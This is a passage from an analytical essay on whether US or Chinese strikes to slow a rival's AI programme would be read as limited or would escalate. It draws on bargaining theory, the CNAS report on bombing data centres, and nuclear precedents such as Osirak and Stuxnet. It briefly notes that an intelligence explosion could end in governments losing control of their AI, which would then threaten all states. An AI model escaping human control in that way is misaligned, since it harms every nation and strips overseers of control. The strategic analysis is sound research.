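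The target could also restore its deterrent in dangerous ways, such as giving junior officers authority to launch or letting computers order retaliation if they detect an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the less confident nuclear states are in their ability to retaliate after a first strike, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. A strike meant to slow a rival could thus raise the risk of nuclear war without giving the attacker usable power over that rival.

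### From invention to deployed forces

An AI system may design a new drone in an afternoon, but an army needs factories, parts, trained units and tactics before it can use a million of them. Fearon expects that turning the idea into a working force would take thousands of decisions, and that people and organisations would disagree about many of them. He suspects that AI's most important military effect may be on the defence industry, where the state that reorganised its production best would win. How well a state did this would depend on the quality of its government as well as its AI.

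*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think states are unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast a state can make them. Like Delaney, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. A state at AI capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

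The Center for a New American Security's report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise warns that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would need to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some fields it might not be able to turn AGI into power at all.

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and expects superintelligence to compress a century of such progress into less than a decade. But at ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead equals only two and a half years of normal progress. Military technology would have to advance at eighty times the normal pace for a three-month lead to equal 20 years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons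 to deter the coalition.

Davidson's figures for industry support the same conclusion. He estimated that the number of factories and machines would take about a year to double after AGI arrived. If two equal economies grew at that rate and one started three months earlier, the leader would have only 19% more factories and machines. He later came to think that faster growth was more plausible, because AI might improve greatly before the industrial expansion began. If the doubling time were one month, the same head start would give the leader eight times as many.

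Aschenbrenner accepts that frictions could slow this down, but he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. His examples, which all need less industry than a large army, are superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten enemy officials and their families, and biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. Fearon considers targeted pathogens a real risk, though he thinks human genetic variety and the complexity of immune systems might make them hard to design. Hacking best suits a lead of a few months, but by itself it disables nuclear weapons only temporarily.

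In a note on first strikes, Aschenbrenner expects states to have a strong incentive to disable enemy data centres before the enemy gains "a sufficient physical advantage", such as missile defence or drone swarms. His account therefore implies a period between having the better AI and having irresistible power, during which the follower could still respond.

Rapid progress that might give the leader this power could also prevent the leader from using it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage over anyone. The uncontrolled AI would probably threaten the target state too.

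### Temporary, economic and permanent superiority

A large AI lead would most plausibly give the leader a temporary military advantage. The leader might find weaknesses in the rival's networks, make better use of its own existing missiles, or field a new weapon before the rival can counter it. That could decide a conflict over disputed territory, and would give the rival good reason to fear a crisis during the months the advantage lasts. But the advantage ends when the rival adapts, unless the leader uses it to do lasting damage. If that meant attacking the rival's nuclear forces, the leader would have to start a war that might destroy its own cities, using a plan it could not have tested.

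Lasting economic superiority is also possible, and nuclear weapons would do little to prevent it, because a target's threat to start a nuclear war over its rival's economic growth would not be credible. Yet even a hundredfold income gap would not let the leader send an army into the target's capital. North Korea's government has survived larger economic disparities. A great power would still regard a fall to North Korea's relative position as a disaster, even if no one invaded it.

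Permanent domination requires much more. A country could achieve it by disarming its target and then preventing it from rebuilding its forces. Davidson suggests another way, which is to seize resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be far richer than all others. If it took those resources while it was ahead, its rivals could later match its technology but never its output. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the new resources. If it could not, expansion into space would preserve the existing imbalance but not increase it.

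A leader might also keep its rival permanently behind through repeated sabotage and small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. This version of premise 4 best withstands Fearon's objections, because it leaves the rival's nuclear weapons in place. It would fail if the rival ever chose to risk war rather than accept another demand. The leader would also have to keep up the pressure for as long as the rival could rebuild.

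## Who believes that AI leads compound

After a strike that slows its AI development, a government has to act on what its leaders already believe about how much AI progress speeds up further AI research, because it cannot wait for researchers to settle the question. Mueller gives such beliefs more weight than the facts. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors similarly distinguish strategic reality from strategic perception. They write that a disarming first strike with AI may be a technical fantasy, but a state could still attack because it fears that a rival is close to being able to carry one out.

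Leaders considering war compare it with the future they expect if they stay at peace. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. Whether they expect such a defeat depends largely on whether they think a follower can catch up.

### American claims about a lasting lead

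An American can want the United States to reach AGI first without believing that the winner would stay ahead for good. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". Being first could be critical because a lead compounds, but a government might also want to be first to gain a single new weapon or a few profitable years. The RAND analysts Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, whom Fearon quotes in his chapter, list the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons" among the problems AGI might cause. Such a weapon could give its owner a large advantage even if AI progress never accelerated.

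Other Americans do predict a lasting lead. The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction is the clearest case, because Hendrycks and his co-authors attribute a first mover's lasting advantage to AI that improves AI. Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the US Defense Department, also says in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that AGI could bring "decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage". He adds that as more governments realise this, they may be more tempted to start a pre-emptive war. Beall calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible, but he says the idea is spreading in capitals around the world.

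The AI companies describe compounding more often than permanent dominance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If it is happening at several companies at once, it need not leave any one of them far ahead. The essay also calls for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate, which is at odds with seeking sole control. But Amodei has argued elsewhere that recursive self-improvement would favour the United States over China, a claim that Parker Whitfill disputes.

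Anthropic's policy essay about AI leadership in 2028 is more explicit about the rivalry with China. It says Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but lack the computing power to keep up, and have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and copying American models through distillation. Anthropic also expects "a period of great acceleration", partly because AI increasingly helps to train new AI. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that, if progress is about to accelerate and China is close only because of loopholes, closing them now would leave China much further behind than closing them a few years ago would have.

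These statements are weak evidence of what American leaders privately believe. Mueller points out that AI companies have strong incentives to describe AGI as transformative, because this attracts investment. A company raising money for data centres gains little by telling investors that its rivals will catch up within months. Some American strategists, including Fearon, reject the strong claims.

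### What Chinese policymakers seem to expect

Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. His testimony is among the best evidence that they see AI differently. A government with those priorities treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It would measure its position by how widely its economy uses AI, and would not necessarily see a few months' delay at the frontier as a permanent defeat.

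China's older planning documents fit this reading. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely examines China's 2017 targets, which included an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030. He converts that to about $190 billion, less than the $224 billion forecast for the US market in the same year. Because China would still trail the United States if it met the target, he reads it as ordinary industrial ambition. However, the plan came out more than five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders understand AI now.

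There is also evidence that their priorities are changing. In his 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that the truth was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but China's AI community does not treat it as a guiding aim the way Silicon Valley does, and Stokes adds that it might never do so.

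Mueller suggests that China may be content to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, learning from them by espionage, and relying on its own ability to put the technology to use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use an AGI built by a private company. This strategy makes sense only if a follower can catch up, so someone who accepted premises 2 and 3 would expect it to fail.

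The fast-follower strategy also gives China a reason not to attack American laboratories, since a strike would interrupt the research it hopes to copy. The strategy is less reassuring if China is the target, because a government willing to be six months behind may still not tolerate losing the data centres it needs to follow.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website Kritik Bakis, holds that whether China races will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. Stricter American export controls affect that judgement by making it harder to catch up. If the essay is right, a strike meant to slow China's AI progress could also end its present calm. Chinese leaders who have watched their companies stay a few months behind for years have good reason to think leads are temporary, but they might think otherwise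 after losing their best data centres and their access to foreign chips.

Most of this evidence is American interpretation of Chinese policy. Public documents could describe a general-purpose approach even if China had a secret AGI programme or its leaders disagreed with each other. The evidence makes it doubtful that Chinese leaders as a group already accept the compounding argument, but planning an attack on the assumption that they reject it would be risky.

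### What Jacob Stokes proposed

The reaction to Stokes's report gives some idea of how Americans and Chinese read each other's intentions. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August 2026. Stokes, a former White House official, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program. He asks how the American and Chinese governments would compete if AGI were imminent or already existed, but does not predict whether it will arrive.

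Stokes makes nine recommendations in his summary. He wants the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, though none of the nine recommendations mentions bombing. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets there first. The other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI and better ways of tracking progress towards it.

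TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes how Stokes ranks the forms of intervention. A state could sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" by sending in agents or by hacking. Stokes thinks such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Съветник на Обама* ("Adviser to Obama"), reports his reasoning that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. Missiles and bombs are the last option, which Stokes calls the most dangerous and the most likely to cause escalation. He notes that conventional weapons can destroy data centres, but bombing would cross a line that neither the United States nor China has yet crossed with the other.

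According to press accounts, Stokes considers strikes both before and after China develops AGI. He has in mind a surprise breakthrough that brings China close to AGI or gives it AGI first. American agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify a strike. He compared this with how policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and then worked "backwards from the science to the policy implications".

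None of this requires believing that leads compound. Stokes denies that AGI would bring dominance automatically, and his advice to steal Chinese AGI implies that a follower could recover by copying. He also divides the future into four phases, and both countries have AGI in the last. His case for considering an attack seems to rest on what China might do with an early lead, such as building new cyber weapons, rather than on the idea that the lead would be permanent.

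Stokes also ranks attacks by method, with hacking below bombing, and leaves out how far each would set the target back. A target that believed premises 1 to 4 would care more about the setback than the method, and hidden sabotage can cause a larger setback than a missile. Stokes's expectation that cyberattacks will provoke only mild retaliation is therefore more likely to be right if the target thinks it can catch up. According to Dir.bg, the report does not consider how China would be likely to respond to the bombing of its data centres.

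### From scenario exercise to call for war

The headlines made a proposal to study intervention sound more like a proposal to attack. TechRadar's began "Bomb Chinese data centers". Wilkins (2026) was more careful in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism whose standfirst mentioned only preparing drills. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an online database of AI incidents, presented the exercise as a plain recommendation to strike. The database carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

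Smaller changes had a similar effect. TechRadar introduced the sabotage passage by writing that the United States "should" try it, while Dir.bg wrote that it could. The quoted words refer to "the leading state" and do not name China, so Stokes may have been describing what either government could do if it fell behind. Both outlets reported that he treated AGI as inevitable, although the summary presents its arrival as an assumption.

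The headlines had a basis, since Stokes discussed bombing as a real option and asked agencies to start on the intelligence that would justify it. But CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter that promoted the report on 2 September, does not mention that the report discusses strikes. It says only that Stokes examines the choices and risks facing both countries.

Within days, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline accused an American think tank of proposing to attack Chinese data centres and called the idea "extremely reckless". Guancha objected that the report used an unrealised technological hypothesis to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, had already said that striking data centres because of how China might one day use them would be "the height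 of recklessness".

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, went further and likened talk of such attacks to terrorism. It presented the report as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from disputes over rules to "fantasies of force". It also stressed CNAS's ties to the US government. Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of the think tank, later became the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, and the article suggested that Stokes's ideas might enter official policy in the same way.

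Both articles are media commentary, not statements by the Chinese government. Global Times writes for foreign readers, so its anger may be partly for effect. Still, neither publication argued that a delay would leave China permanently behind. Guancha thought AGI was hypothetical, and Global Times objected to American hegemony and the danger of war between nuclear powers.

### A target that doubts compounding

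The target's leaders may tolerate a delay if they think they can catch up. Suppose an attacker secretly spoils a Chinese training run and sets the laboratory back three months. Leaders who see AI as a general-purpose technology might treat this as damaging espionage, and respond with better security and a cyberattack of their own. They would be less tolerant of a missile strike, even if they expected to make up the lost time, because it would kill people on Chinese territory and might also shut down AI services in hospitals and factories.

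A government that thinks the argument that AI leads compound is probably wrong could still react to a strike as though much of it were right. Suppose the target's leaders think there is a one-in-five chance that the delay will be permanent, and regard permanent inferiority as 50 times as bad as a delay they can make up. The expected harm is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50, or 10.8 times that of a recoverable delay. These numbers are illustrative, but leaders who saw the stakes this way would have to be nearly certain that they could recover before they treated the strike as a nuisance.

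People who doubt that AI leads compound can still be deeply suspicious of the attacker. A Chinese official who thinks superintelligence is a story for investors might read American essays that promise a lasting lead and conclude that influential Americans want a permanent advantage and think an early lead will bring it. If the United States then attacked Chinese data centres, the official could reasonably see the attack as an attempt to act on that belief, even if the belief seemed mistaken, and might think another attack was inevitable.

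Writings can have this effect without mentioning recursive self-improvement. The CNAS newsletter that promoted Stokes's report also featured an article by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, who argue that restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment would limit what China can produce "for years to come", and that the United States needs such controls to maintain and extend its lead. The newsletter also describes a report by Daniel Remler, who wants policymakers to stop thinking in terms of a race and to measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI. A suspicious reader could quote Egan and Nie and ignore Remler. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit what they already suspect.

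He therefore advises a state that leads in AI not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential while its rival feels insecure. The US government can follow this advice in its own speeches, but the companies raising money to build AGI have much more influence on how people see it.

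## Why a promise of limited aims is hard to believe

A government that has just carried out a slowing strike will want the target to believe that it sought only delay. The target cannot observe the attacker's motive, so it must infer it from the attacker's actions. Even if the target correctly concludes that the attacker is sincere, it must still consider what the attacker will do later with the lead the strike created. Either difficulty could make premise 5 true, which requires only that the target cannot rely on the attacker's restraint.

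### What a strike reveals about motive

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target's leaders initially see a 20% chance that the attacker seeks dominance and an 80% chance that its aims are limited. They believe that a state seeking dominance would carry out a slowing strike with probability 0.9, and a state with limited aims with probability 0.5. Before any strike, the probability that the attacker would seek dominance and strike is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, and the probability that it would have limited aims and strike is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. After a strike, the probability that the attacker seeks dominance rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or 31%.

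This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The result depends on the ratio of the two strike probabilities, here 9 to 5, not on how common strikes are, so probabilities of 0.09 and 0.05 would also give 31%.

Limited aims remain more than twice as likely as dominance, so the strike alone does not prove that the attacker seeks dominance. But the rise in the probability of dominance from 20% to 31% may be enough to change the target's response. If resisting leaves the target 10 units worse off but prevents a loss of 40 units when the attacker seeks dominance, resistance is worthwhile once that probability passes 25%.

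Repeated strikes that climbed MAIM's escalation ladder could make the target more suspicious. If the same two probabilities applied each time, a second strike would raise the target's estimate to 45% and a third to 59%. The estimate would rise less if the target had ignored a clear warning, because even an attacker with limited aims would then probably strike again.

### Why an assurance changes nothing

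The attacker now announces that it wants only a few months' delay. A state with limited aims would say this because it is true, but a state seeking dominance would also say it, to discourage the target from resisting. If both were certain to make the announcement, the estimated probability that the attacker seeks dominance would stay at 31%. Even if one in twenty dominance-seeking governments refused to lie, it would fall only to 30%.

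Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved a similar result about states that are unsure how willing an opponent is to fight. In his model, one state decides how much territory to seize after its opponent announces which interests it would defend. If some announcement led the first state to seize less, the opponent would make that announcement whether or not it was true. The first state therefore ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if the opponent had said nothing. Fearon's model concerns willingness to fight rather than aims, but the reasoning carries over if attackers with limited and unlimited aims alike want the target to stay calm.

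In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. A state seeking dominance in AI would have the same reason to present its strike as a reluctant safety measure.

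An announcement can be informative if it carries a burden or risk that a state of the other kind might be unwilling to accept. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public statements that would hurt leaders at home if they proved false. Most of these show that a state is ready to fight. A strike to slow a rival also shows this very convincingly, but it does not prove the attacker's restraint, which is what the attacker needs to prove.

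Fearon also allows that statements may be credible between states that meet in similar situations often enough to value their reputations. This is less reassuring if the attacker expects a permanent lead, because it would then need the target's trust less in the future.

### The power that the attacker will hold later

Even if the attacker proved that it wanted only delay, its commitment problem would remain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's work to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war from hidden information and especially from commitment problems.

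Fearon argues that because war is costly, two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to honour the settlement once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In this account, the states understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion.

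Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, oil sellers would have competed less, and one could have predicted higher prices without knowing anything about Saddam Hussein's future intentions. Similarly, a state with a large AI lead might drive a harder bargain over trade, chips or disputed territory even if it had never planned to dominate anyone.

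Another of Fearon's cases is closer to a slowing strike, because the immediate demand was small. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press them for more. Fearon thinks that Stalin could not commit himself to asking for nothing more, and that this may have contributed to a war both sides wanted to avoid.

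A second invented example shows how the same problem could follow a slowing strike. Everything in dispute between the two states is worth 1. If the target fights immediately, it can expect to secure 0.45 and lose 0.15 in the fighting, for a net 0.30. If it waits until the attacker's lead has grown, it will be able to net only 0.10. It therefore accepts the delay only if it immediately gains at least 0.20 by other means, such as money, territory or a supply of chips.

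Both states could do better than this. Suppose that fighting now would also reduce the attacker's payoff by 0.15, to 0.40. The war would destroy a total of 0.30, so any lasting settlement that gave the target between 0.30 and 0.60 would be at least as good as war for both. The attacker might sincerely promise the target 0.35. But once its lead has grown, it can offer as little as 0.10 and the target will have no better alternative, so the target disregards the promise and counts only what it receives before then.

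Motives may change as well. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to it, since people change their minds and new opportunities arise. If each new government had a one-in-ten chance of wanting to exploit the lead, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the next five would want to. A target that expects to catch up within a year has to trust only the current government, while one that expects never to catch up has to trust every later government too.

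### Why a large, fast shift is worse

The example assumes that the attacker will concede as little as possible once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks when even the largest credible concession would be too small. A state cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting, so an attacker that could get 0.60 by fighting after the shift could credibly leave the target with at most 0.40. That is more than the 0.30 the target would get by fighting now, so an attacker willing to concede that much could still keep the peace.

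Now suppose the shift is larger, and the attacker could later get 0.75 by fighting. It could then credibly promise the target at most 0.25, so the target does better to fight immediately. In Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the attacker's position improves by 0.35, from 0.40 to 0.75, while peace would save only 0.30.

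The speed of the target's decline matters because the attacker may be able to compensate the target only gradually. In the earlier case, the target's position falls from 0.30 to 0.10. If the attacker can transfer at most 0.05 a year and the fall takes four years, the transfers offset each year's loss as it happens, and the target can still fight if the transfers stop. If the fall takes one year, the target receives a single transfer of 0.05 and is then left with 0.10. The total of 0.15 is half of what it could have secured by fighting at the start.

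Compounding can produce a shift of this kind. Under exponential growth, a target that has suffered a short halt loses nothing more in relative terms by waiting, but under hyperbolic growth, most of its loss comes late and suddenly. A target that expected hyperbolic growth could hold off right after the strike, but it would have to act before the steep part of the curve, without knowing when that would begin.

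Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A rival that believes him would find little reassurance in a promise to seek only a temporary lead.

Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also gives military strength. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state keeps giving way and never fights. But it may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would suddenly make the other side much stronger. In AI, the nearest equivalent may be the point at which one side fully automates its research. A target might tolerate several minor acts of sabotage but react violently to one that would let the attacker reach that point alone.

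The shift in power needed to make war certain depends on how destructive the war would be. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, Powell finds that the chance of victory must shift by more than d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain between patient states. A war that destroyed a fifth would require a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift could be large enough. Under this theory, a target therefore has little reason to start an all-out nuclear war over a delay. Less destructive retaliation, such as sabotaging the attacker's data centres, is more plausible, although it would not settle the contest permanently, as war does in Powell's model.

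German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Fearon thinks this fear made them much more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it alone produced the First World War. A commitment problem could likewise make the target of a slowing strike more willing to escalate without making escalation certain.

### Telling a defensive delay from an offensive one

An attacker may sincerely regard its strike as defensive and still endanger the target. In what Jervis calls the security dilemma, many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping. Whatever Britain intended, that navy also gave it a means of coercion, because it could raid other countries' coasts, block their trade and isolate their colonies. British leaders saw the German fleet as a weapon against Britain but often overlooked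 the threat their own fleet posed to German trade.

The dilemma is less severe when defensive measures look different from offensive ones. A border fortress, for example, protects its owner without helping it to invade. A strike meant to slow a rival's AI is harder to identify as defensive. A state afraid of its rival's AI would attack much the same data centres as a state seeking dominance, probably with the same weapons. Both might keep their own laboratories running, the dominance-seeking state to increase its lead and the frightened one because it expected its rival to recover and resume the race.

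This similarity limits what the target can infer from a strike. If both kinds of attacker were equally likely to strike, the target's suspicion would stay at 20%. The target would then have to judge the strike mainly by its effects.

How long the target can wait for better evidence depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable government, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to small disturbances. A target that expects to make up the lost months can wait as Britain did, but one that accepts premises 1 to 4 is in Austria's position and has reason to respond while the evidence is still ambiguous.

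American advisers disagreed along similar lines about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union built the weapon first. Jervis notes that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

### Whether sabotage preserves the balance

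Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticise MAIM's threat to sabotage the development of superintelligence as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, because the state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor and a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to maintain some balance of power. They admit that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But they expect norms to change as governments recognise the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

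A follower that delays a leader can credibly claim to be preventing a monopoly, provided that the delay is no longer than the leader's lead. If it is longer, the follower ends up ahead. If the follower then automates its own research, it is making the bid for dominance that it claimed to be preventing.

The attacker may not be able to control which of these outcomes occurs. A strike planned to delay the target by four months could delay it by ten if replacement equipment proved hard to obtain. A leader that strikes a follower would find it even harder to argue that its aims are limited, because any delay adds to its existing lead unless the leader also slows its own programme. Sabotage therefore preserves the balance only if the attacker does not pull ahead.

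MAIM's supporters have not always presented balance as its only goal. The essay in Time describes the scheme as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" as well as to prevent escalation and restrain rivals. If the United States struck China to keep an existing advantage, China could hardly believe the strike was meant to restore balance.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war more plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. This reasoning applies equally to a state that has just carried out a slowing strike. If it attacked despite the target's promise of peaceful use, it cannot expect the target to trust the same promise in return.

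### What neither side can see

The claim of self-defence also requires the attacker to know that the target was bidding for dominance. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China can observe each other's progress well enough. Governments can track a rival's chips, computing power and data centres, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much and be harder to detect. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although the United States had been monitoring Chinese AI for years.

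Arnold gives three further reasons why observation may fail. A breakthrough could come too quickly for intelligence agencies to recognise it in time. The work might be spread across too many laboratories and sites to watch. Spying might increase tension, because an agent who finds out how advanced a project is could also steal its methods. A state that feared sabotage would have an incentive to spread false reports that its AI was less advanced than it was.

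These limits could lead a state to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Even fairly accurate intelligence could lead to many attacks on harmless projects if real bids were rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 projects are real bids, and that analysts flag 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag nine real bids and nine harmless projects, so half of the strikes on flagged projects would hit harmless ones.

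A mistaken strike would look especially suspicious to its target. In the Bayesian example, the target thought that an attacker with limited aims would strike with probability 0.5. If the target's leaders know that their project was harmless, they may think such an attacker would have had little reason to strike, and lower the probability to 0.1. Their estimate of the chance that the attacker seeks dominance would then be 69% instead of 31%. The target would be less suspicious if it realised how poor the attacker's information was, but the attacker might be reluctant to reveal that.

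The attacker can make a similar mistake about the target's response. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if, despite earlier escalation, a state protects its projects against sabotage and refuses transparency and negotiation, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a state that only feared another strike would also have reason to protect its data centres and keep inspectors away. Its precautions could then lead the attacker to strike again.

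Arnold describes how this could spiral, as each side might decide to attack first because it expects its rival to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor observation and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, not the days or weeks that some critics fear, which would give rivals time to respond. They want talks and inspections to reduce the remaining uncertainty. That is a reasonable defence of the full proposal, but it offers little help to a target struck before any inspections exist.

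An attacker might try to reassure the target by opening its own laboratories to inspection, but inspectors allowed into its data centres might learn how to sabotage them. Fearon describes a similar trade-off before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Japan's forces were stronger than Russian leaders believed, and convincing those leaders of this might have brought concessions. But Japan could not have explained how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

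## When a slowing strike could be read as limited

Several governments have attacked a rival's nuclear programme to delay it. These attacks are the closest precedents for a slowing strike, and the targets' reactions help to show whether the target thought the attacker wanted only delay and, separately, whether the target could recover.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor in Iraq that had not yet begun to operate. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, finds no substantial delay. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. The CIA thought the reactor could produce about 1 kg a year, while the Israeli estimate was about 8 kg,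 and even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg. Making enough for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, in a building where French technicians worked all the time. France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

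Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about what Israel interrupted. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon. An article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College quotes Braut-Hegghammer's study, which calls Iraq's effort before the raid "both directionless and disorganized", so Saddam may have given an order without having a working programme. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) also concludes that the raid accelerated Iraq's attempt to develop weapons.

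Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and did not go to war with Israel over the raid. But Saddam told his physicist that Iraq would need something to deter future Israeli aggression, so he evidently thought Israel might attack again.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel were behind it and that it had disabled nearly 1,000 of about 5,000 centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, but some experts doubted this because Iranian enrichment had recovered. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka concluded that the worm had not been very effective and might even have helped Iran. Iran replaced the damaged machines and did not respond with military force. It seems not to have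 known at first that it was under attack, so its early calm is weak evidence of how it would have read an open strike.

In June 2025 Israel fought a 12-day war with Iran, and the United States bombed the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said the bombing had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested the bombing had set the programme back by only a few months.

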